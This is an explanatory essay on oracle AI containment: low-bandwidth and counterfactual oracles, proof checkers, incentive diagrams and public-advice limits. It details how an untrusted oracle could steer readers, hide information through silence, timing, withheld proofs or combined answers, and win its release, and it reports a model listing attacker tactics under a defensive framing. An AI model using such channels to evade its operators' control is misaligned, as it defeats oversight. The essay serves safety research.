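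Readers rated ChatGPT's advice as more plausible when it came with an argument (3.95 versus 3.29 on the same scale), but they were no more likely to follow it. People who followed the advice also found it more plausible when they thought it came from ChatGPT than when they thought the same words came from a moral advisor. Krügel and colleagues suspect that people first accept the advice because it relieves them of a difficult choice, and then look for a reason. On this account, people who can't point to the adviser's authority tell themselves that the advice makes sense. The data fit this account, but the experiment did not test it separately.

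Prior knowledge gives readers some protection. In the policy conversations, the AI's advantage over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew relatively little about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew more. Judges may resist a risk score for a similar reason, since they have made many such decisions and formed their own view of the defendant. They may also resist it because their decisions have real consequences, or because the score's advice was often poor. Comparing judges with people who spent five minutes on a trolley problem for $1.25 can't show which of these differences matters most.

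In the election experiments, an effect that barely showed in what people said became clear once voting cost a dollar. This is a small hint that stakes matter, but the experiments did not vary the stakes alone. None of these experiments varied how long readers had to decide, so they give little idea of how depositors would react to an answer on Thursday about a bank that might fail by Friday.

### Answers chosen for a distant result

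In these experiments, a formula produced the recommendations given to judges from criminal records, and the researchers randomly assigned the moral advice and the election forecasts. None of these short answers was chosen to steer people towards a distant goal, so the studies measured influence but did not show whether a system could exploit it by choosing its answers.

The AI systems in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments chose their words, as instructed, to change the reader's opinion or get a donation by the end of the conversation. To reach a goal months away, a system would also have to predict what people would do with their new opinions, how other people would respond, and which effects would last. Most of the change in opinion had disappeared by the follow-up survey. That fading would be little protection against a bank run, which needs to last only a few days.

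How far a system could steer an outcome also depends on who sees which answer. In Westwood and colleagues' voting game, a lopsided forecast lowered both teams' turnout by about the same amount. If the teams are the same size, a system that had to give everyone the same forecast could lower turnout but could hardly favour either team. A system that could give each team a different forecast could tell one that the race was even and the other that it had a 90% chance of winning. Going by the game's results, the second team's turnout would then fall by about 7 points relative to the first team's, enough to decide a close election.

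## Restricting the permitted answers as a guarantee of safety

A system would need only two permitted forecasts, "even" and "90%", to treat the two teams differently, so a short list of answers doesn't by itself prevent steering. The list may still prevent the particular disaster its writers had in mind. That is the purpose of the *low-bandwidth oracle*, one of the two remedies Armstrong and O'Rourke proposed, which must choose its answer from a short list that people have judged safe in advance.

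### How a low-bandwidth oracle works

The operators first write a list of permitted outputs, leaving out any that might lead people to release the system. They can consider outputs one by one, or estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and permit only shorter ones. In the extreme case, the list contains just "yes" and "no". Armstrong and O'Rourke think either word is highly unlikely to get a system released.

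The operators then reward the oracle for one answer at a time. Suppose L is a list of companies, and the question is whose shares will do best over the next week. At the end of the week the oracle receives

R = (|L| − r) / (|L| − 1)

where |L| is the number of companies and r is the rank of the one it chose. With five companies, the best choice earns 1, the second best 0.75 and the worst 0. The episode then ends, and the oracle must have no stake in anything that happens later. An oracle that cared about its total reward over many questions might give a series of answers that were harmless separately but dangerous together.

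A short list doesn't limit people to simple questions. To find out which of 20 research projects deserves money, they could fund the oracle's choice along with another project picked at random, and reward the oracle according to how much better its choice turned out. The judgement can be entirely subjective, provided the oracle knows its judges well enough to predict it. (This also gives the oracle a reason to prefer projects that will impress the judges.)

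Finally, the operators should choose questions whose best answer stays the same when the oracle announces it. Armstrong and O'Rourke call a reward *top answer preserving* if

argmax over o′ in L of E(R(o′) | o = ∅) = argmax over o′ in L of E(R(o′))

Here o is what the oracle prints, ∅ is a blank answer, and "argmax" gives the answer o′ with the highest expected reward. The left side is the answer that would score best if the oracle printed nothing, and the right side is the answer that scores best when the oracle prints it.

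The bank question passes this test. After a blank, the bank fails 40% of the time, so "no" is the better answer. "No" is also more likely than "yes" to come true once published (95% against 90%). But publishing "no" cuts the chance of failure from 40% to 5%. The test ensures only that readers' reactions don't change which answer the oracle gives. If a published "yes" came true 96% of the time, the question would fail the test. To apply the test, the operators therefore have to know how the public would react to an answer they may never publish, to within a few percentage points.

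### What the guarantee assumes

To conclude that such a system is safe because of its list, one needs four premises:

1. Its answers are its only route to the outside world.
2. Every answer on the list is safe, whatever question it answers.
3. Safe answers remain safe when people put them together.
4. Readers go on taking each answer to mean what it meant when somebody judged it safe.

The system must also remain useful, since a machine with an empty list would satisfy all four.

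It is hard to find an answer that is safe for every question. The number 30 is harmless as an answer to which bus goes to the station, but could be fatal as an answer to how many tablets to take. People therefore have to judge each answer together with each question. Two answers and 50 questions make 100 pairs, which a committee could review, but a thousand answers to the same questions make 50,000. Limiting the length of answers has the same problem, since a one-bit "yes" was enough to flood the valley below the dam.

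Armstrong and O'Rourke avoid some of this by counting an answer as safe if it doesn't lead to the system's release. By that standard even a public "yes" about the bank is safe, so a regulator shouldn't read "safe" in its ordinary sense.

The meaning of an answer can also drift. Suppose lifeguards fly a yellow flag to tell bathers to take care. If they fly it every day from June onwards, bathers learn to ignore it, and by August they take it to mean that the water is fine, even though the list of flags hasn't changed. Rewarding an oracle for one answer at a time removes its reason to cause such a drift deliberately, but drift can also happen unintentionally, as it did with the flags. Some readers misunderstand an answer from the start, like the participants in the election experiment who mistook a chance of winning for a share of the vote.

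### Silence and delay

A yes/no oracle that may also stay silent has three possible answers. If it can reply once, in any of ten minutes, it has 21, because it can say yes or no in each minute or never reply. Its answer can then carry up to 4.4 bits instead of one, so people who vet only the two words miss most of the information it can convey.

The timing problem is easier to fix. *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* (Christiano, 2010) puts a filter between the system and its readers. The filter accepts messages only during the first ten minutes and always reports after exactly ten minutes.

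Silence is harder to deal with, because sometimes a system really can't find an answer. Database privacy researchers have studied a similar problem. Suppose three colleagues' salaries add up to £90,000, and somebody asks for the largest. If the largest is £30,000, an honest answer would reveal all three salaries, so the database refuses. But it would refuse only in that case, so the refusal reveals them too. *Query Auditing*, a set of lecture slides from UT Austin, warns that refusals can leak sensitive data this way.

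Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim (2005) propose the remedy in *Simulatable auditing*. The database decides whether to answer using only what the questioner already knows, such as the earlier questions and answers, and never the true answer to the new question. It would then refuse to reveal the largest salary, whatever that salary was. The questioner could have predicted the refusal, so she learns nothing from it.

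An oracle's operators could copy this by deciding in advance which questions it will answer. But that covers only the operators' refusals, not the oracle's. When the oracle prints nothing, nobody outside can tell whether it couldn't answer or held an answer back. By choosing which of 8,000 questions to leave unanswered, it could convey a kilobyte of text, even if every answer it gave was correct.

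Silence can do harm even when the adviser is on the reader's side. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (Mattsson, Berker and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which a defender is equally likely to be strong or weak. The attacker doesn't know which she is, but an AI system does and can publish proof of it. Without the AI system, the attacker launches a minor attack and the defender's payoff is 2. With it, proof is published whenever she is strong, so the attacker doesn't attack and her payoff is 3. But the attacker then takes silence to mean that she is weak and launches a major attack, which gives her −10. Her average payoff therefore falls from 2 to −3.5. It would have stayed at 2 if the system could have committed in advance to revealing nothing.

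### Putting safe answers together

Suppose people are confident that any message of up to five bits is safe, but their question has 1,024 possible answers, which takes ten bits. They might ask one oracle for the first five bits and a second oracle for the rest. Each oracle picks from 32 safe answers, but the reader combines them into one of 32 × 32 = 1,024 messages that nobody has judged. If one of those messages is dangerous, two oracles that answered at random would produce it once in 1,024 attempts on average. Two oracles that both stood to gain from it could produce it every time, even though each half would pass inspection.

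Yes/no answers add up in the same way. Someone who asks whether the first bit of a text is a 1, then whether the second is, and so on, can get any *n*-bit text out of *n* answers. At five bits a letter, 500 answers spell out 100 letters. A user might ask such questions simply because she wants a longer answer than the rules allow. Answers to more ordinary questions also add up. If a company follows an oracle's advice on 20 yes/no decisions, the oracle has chosen one of 1,048,576 possible courses of action for it.

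Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend finishing with each answer before asking for the next. The operators check the first half, reward the first oracle and shut it down before consulting the second, so the first oracle gains nothing from what the second adds. This works only if people can check the first half without the second. They can if the ten bits name a town and then a street, because they can find out whether the town is right, but not if the bits are the code to a padlock, which can only be tested whole.

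Checking answers one at a time is also slow. Waiting to check each answer before asking the next question, 20 questions about share prices a week ahead would take 20 weeks, and two about a drug's effects after ten years would take 20 years. *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (Sarma and Hay, 2017) lists a related proposal to reset the oracle after each question so that it can't carry a plan from one answer to the next. But people who read the answers still remember the earlier ones and may combine them.

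Another safeguard is to fix the questions in advance. If the operators choose each question after seeing the previous answer, a series of 20 yes/no questions can branch into more than a million different ones, and the oracle's answers determine which of them the operators ask. A fixed list has only 20, few enough for someone to examine them all and remove any whose answers might be dangerous in combination. The answers still carry 20 bits in total, and the operators can no longer follow up on a surprising one. The online essay *pivotal acts using an unaligned agi* suggests a compromise in which the operators write down beforehand which question will follow each possible answer. It concedes that this could be a severe handicap if they can't work out a useful sequence without seeing the answers first.

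### Letting chance write the list

People can't inspect a trillion possible answers, but they may not need to if dangerous ones are rare. Suppose they want a design for a machine and have a program that tests whether a design is good enough. Most designs that pass are harmless, but a few also serve some hidden purpose of the oracle's, and an untrustworthy oracle would choose one of those. To prevent this, the operators permit only one in every *m* designs, chosen at random, and ban the rest.

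Suppose 10¹² designs pass the test, 10⁶ of those are dangerous, and *m* is 10⁹. On average, the ban leaves 1,000 designs that pass the test and 0.001 dangerous ones. The chance that any dangerous design survives is therefore at most 1 in 1,000. If none survives, the oracle can't supply one, however clever it is.

The operators can specify the surviving designs without writing them out. They pick a *hash function*, a rule that turns any design into a number from 0 to *m* − 1, and permit only the designs numbered 0. Anybody can then check whether a design is permitted. The rule must come from a family in which each design is equally likely to get any number, and knowing one design's number gives no information about another's. With such a rule, the chance that no acceptable design survives is less than *m*/10¹², which is also 1 in 1,000.

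This agrees with the 2^k bound, since a choice among 1,000 designs carries about 10 bits.

| Designs the operators keep | Acceptable designs left, on average | Dangerous designs left, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10¹¹ | 10 | 0.00001 |
| 1 in 10⁹ | 1,000 | 0.001 |
| 1 in 10⁷ | 100,000 | 0.1 |
| 1 in 10⁵ | 10 million | 10 |

To choose *m*, people need a rough idea of how many acceptable designs there are and how many of them are dangerous, but they can't count either group. Trial and error is risky. If they start with the top row and relax the ban one row at a time until they get an answer, an oracle that could have answered immediately might wait for the bottom row, where it would have about ten dangerous designs to choose from. The operators could try several oracles and discard any that seemed to be holding back, but that fails if all of them hold back on the same questions.

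The calculation assumes that an acceptable design is dangerous only if somebody has shaped it for a hidden purpose, and so that dangerous designs are rare. The main objection is that ordinary plans are often unsafe by default. There are far more ways to leave something insecure than to secure it, and a test covers only the precautions its designers thought of. If a health authority asks only for a plan to build a 200-bed hospital by June, many of the plans that meet those conditions will have no backup generator.

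If half of all acceptable plans are unsafe, about half of the plans on the list will be unsafe for any value of *m*. As with the dam, one bit of choice can then be enough to cause harm. If two equally reputable firms could supply the hospital's wiring, and one firm's wiring tends to overheat, an oracle trying to cause a fire could always pick that firm, and its plan would look normal.

Defenders of the method reply to this objection that it removes the adversary, an oracle searching for the worst plan that will pass. People know how to look for the oversights that remain, for example by having an experienced hospital engineer read the plan. Defenders also limit the method to modest requests, because most of the plans that achieve a very ambitious goal might be dangerous. This reply seems right, but it makes safety depend on the engineer. Critics doubt that people will take such care, and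 point to how readily developers connected language models to the internet.

### Proofs as permitted answers

A complete test for acceptable answers is easiest to write in mathematics. A *proof checker* is a program that accepts a formal proof only if each step follows from the axioms and the steps before it. Sarma and Hay note that checking a proof often takes much less computing than finding one, so a simple program can check the work of a far more capable system. In Lean, a widely used system for formal proofs, a small program called the kernel rechecks the finished proof. According to *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean*, a 2026 lecture, the kernel has a couple of thousand lines of code, and no number of bugs in the language model that wrote the proof would endanger the result.

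However, a theorem usually has many valid proofs, and an oracle could convey a message through its choice of proof. Christiano's filter therefore reports only whether the proof was valid. The oracle can't get a false theorem approved, and its only influence over the answer is to withhold a proof that it could have given.

People can still recover a whole proof from these one-bit reports. They first ask whether there is a proof one bit long, then two bits, and so on until the filter reports a success. They then ask whether a proof of that length begins with 0, and continue bit by bit until they have the shortest proof, or the first in numerical order if several are equally short. Any series of yes/no answers can spell out a long text, but here the theorem determines each correct answer.

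This would take a very long time for a long proof. Christiano describes a quicker method that halves the range of possibilities with each question, so a proof a trillion bits long needs only about 80 questions. The operators use about half of them to find the proof's length, and the rest to find how many random conditions they must impose so that only one proof passes. These conditions are a stricter form of the random ban, and because they leave the oracle no choice of proof, the filter can release that proof in full.

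Both methods fail if an oracle withholds proofs. It can pretend that it can't find a short proof, pushing the search towards longer proofs that suit it better. Christiano planned to put each question to a fresh system that cared more about its own immediate reward than about anything later systems might achieve. Readers objected that the systems might all reason alike and so withhold proofs without needing to communicate. He later added a note that the scheme doesn't work.

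*pivotal acts using an unaligned agi* proposes a stronger checker based on *interactive proofs*, in which the checker tests the prover with random questions. Suppose a colour-blind woman wants to check her friend's claim that two balls have different colours. She shows him the balls, holds them behind her back, swaps them or doesn't, then shows them again and asks whether she swapped them. If the balls looked the same to him, he would have to guess, and his chance of being right 20 times in a row would be about one in a million.

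With this kind of test, a modest computer can in principle confirm that *no* proof shorter than a certain length exists. The oracle then has to prove a "no" as well as a "yes", so it can't disguise a refusal as a "no", but it can still refuse openly. The essay calls this a potentially fatal obstacle, because an oracle could steer people towards a particular plan by choosing which questions to leave unanswered.

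### What a checked proof leaves open

A checker confirms that a theorem follows from the axioms, but not that the theorem means what people think it means. The Lean reference manual warns that a check is meaningful only if the formal statement matches the intended one and no imported library contains malicious code that changes how Lean interprets it. Suppose the bank's operators ask for a proof that the bank can repay any 2,000 of its depositors. The claim is true and easy to prove, but it doesn't cover the day when all 10,000 want their money. Publishing the proof might even start a run, since depositors would wonder why anybody had asked for it.

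A mistake in the statement can also make a proof worthless. A checker would accept a proof that every bank with both more cash than deposits and less cash than deposits will survive, because there is no such bank. In an online discussion about how to respond to people who claim to have solved open problems, members of the Lean community suggested checking for code that doesn't compile, a theorem statement that the claimant has altered, and extra axioms.

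The checker may contain mistakes too. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) describes a second complete checker for the current version of Lean. It runs 20% to 50% slower than the original and can check all of mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. A false proof that exploits a bug in one checker may not get past the other. Because the new checker is written in Lean, Carneiro could use Lean to prove that parts of it are correct.

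Software that calculates results without proving them gives less assurance. Sarma and Hay give the example of a computer algebra program that integrates xⁿ as xⁿ⁺¹/(n + 1). This is right for every n except −1, where the formula divides by zero and the correct answer is ln x. They worry that a more general AI system could exploit such flaws to mislead its users.

Most questions people want to ask an oracle have no formal statement. No set of axioms describes the bank's depositors, so there is no theorem about whether they will panic by Friday. *pivotal acts using an unaligned agi* expects a proof oracle to be very useful for mathematics and for designing software and hardware to a specification, but doubts that these uses would be enough for a "pivotal act", one that would prevent an AI catastrophe. In much research, the hard part is working out which theorem to prove. An oracle could suggest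 theorems, but that would give it back the freedom to choose what people read, which the checker had taken away.

### Advice that everyone can read

The dangers discussed so far come mainly from an oracle with aims of its own, but Mattsson and colleagues prove that public advice has limits even when the adviser means well. They ask whether an AI system can help people defend themselves without also helping their attackers, when it can't tell which of them it is talking to. Claude Opus 5.5, a recent language model, refused when they asked for ways to make a coworker unhappy. But when they posed as someone who expected such treatment and asked what to look out for, it listed tactics that an attacker could use.

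The main model is a game in which one player's loss is the other's gain. For example, a guard can watch only one of two doors. A thief gets £3,000 by entering the first door or £1,000 by entering the second, but gets nothing if the guard is watching the door he tries. The guard's best plan is to choose a door at random, with a three-quarters chance of watching the first. Her average loss is then £750 whichever door the thief tries.

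Now suppose an oracle publishes that plan. The thief sees that the guard sometimes watches each door, so he divides his attempts between the doors to make her average loss the same whichever she watches. If he tries the first door with probability *q*, she loses £1,000 × (1 − *q*) on average by watching it and £3,000 × *q* by watching the second. These losses are equal when *q* is ¼, so his best plan is to try the first door a quarter of the time.

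Anyone could work out both plans for two doors without an oracle. With thousands of options, finding a best plan from scratch is much harder. But once the defender's plan is known, the attacker can still find his by solving a set of linear equations. Mattsson and colleagues prove that three things can't all be true:

1. The advice lets the defender work out her best plan in every game.
2. In at least one game, the advice doesn't let the attacker work out his.
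3. The attacker can read the same advice as the defender, along with everything needed to interpret it.

The proof assumes that the attacker can solve the linear equations and any problem the defender can solve. It covers *generic* games, which are almost all games, excluding those with certain coincidences among the payoffs. The proof matters only if solving the equations is easier than finding a plan from scratch, which computer scientists believe but haven't proved.

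This proof doesn't depend on the length of the advice, so it still applies when the list of permitted answers is shortened. If the answers are always enough for the defender to find her best plan, they are enough for the attacker too. For questions like these, making every answer safe conflicts with making the system fully useful.

Less than full help can still favour the defender. In another of their games, there are four equally likely situations, and neither player knows which one holds. In two of them only the defender's choice affects who wins, and in the other two only the attacker's does. With no advice, each player wins half the time. If an oracle always announces the situation, each still wins half the time, because each can use the announcement in only two of the four situations. If the oracle is instead limited to three answers, naming the situation when the defender can use it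 and otherwise printing "one of the other two", the defender wins every time in her two situations and half the time in the others, or three-quarters of the time overall.

That doesn't work in every game. If both players search one of two places for treasure, and share it if they pick the same one, private advice raises the defender's expected share from a half to three-quarters. Public advice leaves it at a half, because the attacker goes to the right place too.

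The theorem no longer applies if the operators give up any one of its three conditions. They could advise only people they have vetted, as developers already do when first releasing some of their most capable models. They could encrypt the advice so that only the defender can read it, or ask questions that a real victim could answer more easily than an attacker. But an attacker can invent a victim's experiences, or behave well for several conversations to obtain one valuable answer. The operators could also make the advice less precise, but Mattsson and colleagues expect commercial pressure to discourage this.

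Private advice doesn't always help the person who gets it, either. In one of their games, it lowers the defender's payoff from 3 to 2. The attacker can't read the advice, but he knows she will be well informed, so he switches to a plan that is worse for her.

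## Removing the system's reason to steer its readers

An oracle that gained nothing from its readers' reactions would have no reason to steer them, however long its answers were. Several designs try to achieve this by changing the system's reward or what it learns from, without restricting its answers. Judging these designs requires knowing when a reward gives a system a reason to steer, and how to tell whether the system acts on that reason.

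### Incentive and ability

A *causal influence diagram* shows a decision and its effects. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) draws the system's decision as a rectangle, its reward as an octagon and everything else as circles. Arrows run from causes to effects, and dotted arrows show what the system knows when it decides.

The oracle earns a reward whenever its answer about the bank is right. Its diagram has an arrow from the answer to the bank's fate, because depositors read the answer. Arrows also run from both the answer and the bank's fate to the reward, because the reward depends on whether they match.

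A system has an *intervention incentive* on some part of the world, X, if control over X would let it earn more:

best expected reward with control of X > best expected reward without it

The oracle's best answer about the bank is "no", which is right 95% of the time. If the oracle could also decide the bank's fate, it would be right every time, so it has an incentive to influence the bank.

The drawing alone is often enough to tell whether the system could have an incentive to change X. After crossing out any dotted arrow that brings the system information it can't use, one looks for a chain of arrows leading from X to the reward. Some choice of numbers would create an incentive if and only if there is such a chain. Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with a system that uses the step count from a fitness tracker to recommend how many calories somebody should eat to stay fit. The system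 would gain if the person exercised more, and also if the tracker were more accurate, because its advice would improve. It would gain nothing from changing an estimate of distance walked that is based only on the step count, because the estimate adds no information to the count.

An incentive is harmless if the system can't act on it. To steer X, the system also needs a chain of arrows from its answer to X. The oracle rewarded for being right has both this chain and the one from X to its reward. Everitt and colleagues give almost the same example, about a forecast that a company will go bankrupt within a week. A designer could remedy this by cutting either the link between the company's fate and the reward or the link between the answer and the company's fate.

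### Would different effects bring a different answer?

A diagram can show that a reward favours steering, but a system may still have learned to ignore how its answers affect readers. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) offers a test by defining an agent as a system that would adapt its behaviour if its actions influenced the world differently. A firm would charge a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to prices. A rock that happens to block a pipe would stay the same if the pipe got wider, so its perfect fit doesn't show that it is aiming at anything.

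Their simplest example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The cheese is in the right-hand square 90% of the time and in the left-hand square the other 10%. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up where it meant to go 75% of the time and slides the opposite way otherwise. If it heads right, it gets the cheese 70% of the time. If the experimenters usually put the cheese on the left, and the mouse has time to learn this, it heads left. It also heads left if the ice gets so bad that it usually slides the wrong way.

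The experimenters can then test what the mouse wants. If they hand out cheese regardless of where the mouse ends up, it stops adapting to the ice, which shows that its position mattered only as a way to get cheese. The bank's operators could run a similar test by grading the oracle's answers with a coin toss. An oracle that was only maximising its grade would stop responding to changes in the depositors, while one that was trying to keep the bank open would keep responding.

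The result of the test depends on whether it includes the process that made the system. If somebody alters a heater so that it cools the room, the old thermostat will still switch it on in the cold, but designers who had known about the change would have built a different thermostat. Kenton and colleagues apply the same reasoning to most systems trained by reward. Their behaviour is fixed once training ends, but retraining them in a different world would change it. Similarly, if the ice-cream seller's customers began to buy more on cold days, his thermometer would go on reading high, but he would replace it with a different one.

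Researchers who change the depositors and question a finished oracle again may therefore miss steering that it learned in training. To detect that steering, they would have to train a new copy among different depositors and compare its answers with the original's.

The test also exposed a weakness in the diagrams. Systems that recommend videos or articles may push people towards extreme opinions, because people with extreme opinions click more predictably. In 2021, Everitt and others proposed rewarding such a system for the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions, instead of for actual clicks. No arrow in their diagram leads from the user's changed opinions to the reward, so the system appears to have no reason to change them.

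But suppose developers built the click model from past users' data, as they commonly do. Those users' clicks reflect how earlier recommendations changed them. If people reacted differently to recommendations, the data would differ, the model would predict different clicks, and the trained system would make different recommendations. The system is therefore influencing people in a goal-directed way, even though the diagram looks the same. Kenton and colleagues, who include Everitt, conclude that such diagrams are reliable only if changing how one part of the world works doesn't alter how the other parts work, apart from the agents' own decisions. An oracle's operators would have the same problem if they graded its unpublished answers with a program trained on data from banks that published their forecasts.

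### Rewarding only the answers that nobody reads

The *counterfactual oracle* is the other design that Armstrong and O'Rourke proposed, besides the short list of permitted answers. It works as follows:

1. The operators ask a question, and the oracle produces its answer.
2. A random device decides whether to hide the answer. It does so only occasionally.
3. If the device doesn't hide the answer, the operators give the oracle a reward of zero and switch it off. Only then do they read the answer.
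4. If the device hides the answer, nobody ever reads it. An automatic system waits for the outcome, compares it with the answer and gives the oracle its reward.

Everitt and colleagues point out that this cuts a different arrow in each case.

| | Answer published | Answer hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Can the answer affect the bank? | Yes | No |
| Can the bank's fate affect the reward? | No, the reward is always zero | Yes |

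The oracle can influence the bank only if people read its answer, and in that case its reward is already fixed at zero. It therefore gains nothing by influencing the bank, or by giving an answer that would persuade people to release the oracle.

Let F be the quantity in question, *o* the oracle's answer and E the event that the device hides it. The reward is S(F, *o*) if E happens and zero otherwise, where S is a proper scoring rule such as −(F − *o*)². The expected reward is therefore

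P(E) × E[S(F, *o*) | E]

The probability P(E) is a constant, so it doesn't affect which answer is best. With the squared penalty, the rest is

−Var(F | E) − (E[F | E] − *o*)²

An oracle whose answers are public can raise its score by making the outcome more predictable, which shrinks the variance. Here the oracle can't affect the variance, because nobody reads its answer when E happens. It can only reduce the second term to zero, by reporting the expected value of F in a world where its answer stays hidden.

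For the bank, the oracle therefore reports a 40% chance of failure, which is the chance if it publishes nothing, rather than the 20% chance if the system didn't exist. This design removes the oracle's reason to steer its readers, but its answers can still influence them. If publishing the 40% forecast frightens enough depositors to raise the chance of failure to 60%, the oracle has harmed the bank without steering anyone.

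It has practical limits too. The automatic scorer must be secure against manipulation, and the outcome must be something it can measure. For the oracle to give a useful answer about whether a medical treatment works, people must try the treatment whenever the device hides the answer. Training is also slow, since the oracle learns only from hidden answers. If the device hides 1% of them, the operators must ask about 100 questions for each one the oracle learns from, and then wait for the result. On the other hand, answers can be any length, and the operators can ask several questions at once and add up the scores.

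### Twenty-six companies

Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network, with one hidden layer of 128 neurons, to forecast the profits of 26 imaginary companies. When nobody saw the forecast, the companies' profits were 25, 24, 23 and so on down to 0. When the forecast was public, investors and customers reacted to it:

actual profit = 70% of the unread profit + 60% of the forecast

The network learned only from hidden forecasts. Its error fell to zero on those but not on published forecasts. For example, if a company would earn 6 with no published forecast, the trained network forecasts 6. Once people read that forecast, the company earns 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8.

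The same rule makes every published forecast too low by 30% of the unread profit, no matter how long training continues. If all 26 companies come up equally often, the squared error on published forecasts should level off at about 19, which means the forecasts typically miss by more than 4.

A self-consistent forecast *o* for the same company must satisfy *o* = 4.2 + 0.6*o*, which gives 10.5. An oracle rewarded for the accuracy of its published forecasts would announce 10.5 and be exactly right. The company would then earn 75% more than if no forecast were published, compared with 30% more after a forecast of 6.

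The experiment confirms that the reward has the intended effect on what the network learns, but it doesn't test resistance to manipulation. The network is too simple to represent the fact that people read its forecasts, and each company has only one self-consistent forecast, so there were no alternatives to select from.

Heitzig objects that the unread forecast describes the wrong situation, because anyone who asks an oracle a question knows she will read the answer. Once she has read it, "assuming I never learn this" is false. The founder of the start-up would be told that her chance of success was 0.4, but her chance would then be 0.31 because she and her investors had read the forecast. Heitzig therefore proposes sets of probabilities that describe what will happen after people read them.

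How serious this is depends on why someone is asking. A depositor deciding whether to leave her savings in the bank needs to know the risk she will face, and a forecast of 40% misleads her if publishing it has raised the chance to 60%. A regulator deciding whether to inspect the bank has more use for the 40% figure, the risk if nobody reads the forecast, because publication doesn't inflate it. If the answer has no effect on the outcome, as with tomorrow's rain, the two kinds of forecast are the same.

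### When other oracles answer

Hiding one oracle's answer achieves little if people can get the answer elsewhere. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore warn operators not to ask a second oracle the same question after the device has hidden the first one's answer. An oracle that expected them to do this would forecast a world in which people had read the second oracle's answer.

*Underspecification of Oracle AI* argues that operators are likely to break this rule, because they will usually want an answer to every question and so will ask again, perhaps in different words. The hidden answers would then come from a world that similar answers had already influenced, so training on them would again favour self-fulfilling forecasts.

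Rival developers could cause the same problem without breaking any rule. Rubi and Johannes imagine that OpenAI and DeepMind each ask their own counterfactual oracle about semiconductor prices. Each oracle predicts as if nobody will read its own forecast, but accounts for people reading the other's. If two such oracles made forecasts for the company that would earn 6, and investors reacted the same way to either forecast, the only consistent pair of forecasts would be 10.5 and 10.5. This is the self-fulfilling answer that the design was meant to avoid.

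Some alternatives have the oracle predict what would happen in a world where it doesn't exist. But people in that world would still want answers and might build another oracle. Suppose there are several oracles, and each predicts a world that contains all the others but not itself. A lone oracle forecasts 6 for the company. With two oracles, each predicts what will happen after people read a forecast of 6, so each forecasts 7.8. With three the forecast is about 8.9, and with four about 9.5, so each extra oracle brings it closer to 10.5. This would not happen if the oracle predicted a world where nobody *can* build an oracle, but nobody knows how to train it to do that, because there are no real outcomes from such a world to train on. Such a world might also be too different from ours for the forecasts to be useful.

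### What past data leave open

Developers would find it much easier to train an oracle on historical records, where its answers can't have affected anything. Rubi and Johannes argue that such records don't determine how the oracle will behave once people start reading its answers.

Suppose an oracle learns from the records of a thousand banks whose depositors had never heard of it. It could learn to report how likely a bank is to fail if the oracle's answer has no effect. It could also learn to report whichever forecast will be most accurate after publication. For every bank in the records, these two rules give the same answer and earn the same score. They differ only when the oracle's answer affects the outcome, and the records contain no such case, so adding a million more banks of the same kind wouldn't help distinguish them.

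Data from published forecasts would distinguish the two rules, but training the oracle for accuracy on those data would reward it for steering readers. Hiding some answers at random avoids both problems, because the oracle learns from cases where people would normally have read its answer but, by chance, did not.

Rubi and Johannes call an oracle *consequence-blind* if it ignores its effects when it chooses a prediction. This is different from predicting what would happen in a world where nobody reads the prediction. Somebody who is asked whether Harry Potter would beat Superman in a fight is describing an imaginary world, but he may choose the answer that will impress his friends. Similarly, an oracle could describe a world without readers but choose its prediction for the effect it will have on its actual readers. In their view, a counterfactual oracle is safer only to the extent that it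 is also consequence-blind.

Even a consequence-blind oracle could make a self-fulfilling forecast. It might accurately model a world that contains an oracle just like itself, without recognising the connection. To predict that world, it would have to predict that oracle's forecast, which depends on another prediction, and so on. The process might settle on a self-consistent answer that nobody had selected for its effects. One remedy is to have the oracle assume that the forecast people read comes from a much simpler system with fixed probabilities, which stops the regress after one step.

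Rubi and Johannes think training is unlikely to produce a fully consequence-blind oracle by default, and don't know how to make one more likely. They are somewhat more hopeful about *myopia*, which means optimizing only the accuracy of the current prediction, not of later ones. Myopia may well be the usual result of training, but they can't guarantee it. A myopic oracle wouldn't give a less accurate answer to make later questions easier, but it might still make a single self-fulfilling prophecy.

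### Training a predictor that has no stake

Bengio and colleagues also train on a fixed set of past records, but they specify more precisely what the system should learn. It should learn the *Bayesian posterior*, the probabilities that follow from the data and a starting set of beliefs, called the prior. The prior favours simple explanations and should have no bias towards any outcome.

Their main training rule is *consequence invariance*. Informally, training must not reward or penalise a predictor for what its published answers cause, or for what anyone predicts or hopes they will cause. Future events may appear in training only as things to forecast. If developers later observe the effects of a published forecast, they may add those effects to the data for a new predictor, as further facts to explain.

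The formal version uses symmetry. Suppose a counter moves one step left or right at a time, and publishing any forecast between 25% and 75% for a step to the right makes that the actual probability. A predictor could then steer the counter to position 5 using only correct forecasts, by forecasting 75% whenever the counter was left of 5 and 25% whenever it was right of 5.

Now swap left and right, as in a mirror. Nothing known in advance favours either direction, so a consequence-invariant predictor must treat them alike. Its forecast of a step to the right from position 3 has to equal its forecast of a step to the left from position −3, and at position 0 it has to say 50%. The predictor that steers towards 5 would say 75% there, so it breaks the rule. More generally, if swapping some future events leaves the past and the prior unchanged, swapping them in the question must leave the forecast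 unchanged too:

Q(y | x) = Q(σy | σx)

where Q is the predictor, σ is the swap, and y is the event forecast in situation x. Bengio and colleagues prove that the posterior has this property. A half-trained predictor usually won't have it, because its errors are lopsided, so they require only that *training* treats mirror-image predictors as mirror images.

The protection is limited by the symmetry it relies on. A predictor that steered the counter towards 0 would still meet the requirement, because 0 is its own mirror image. It also isn't obvious what event would be the mirror image of a bank failure. The bank's survival doesn't qualify, because with no system it is four times as likely as failure. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the strength of the protection depends on how many suitable swaps exist, but they do not analyse this. They also note that the requirement is hard to check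 from a system's answers alone.

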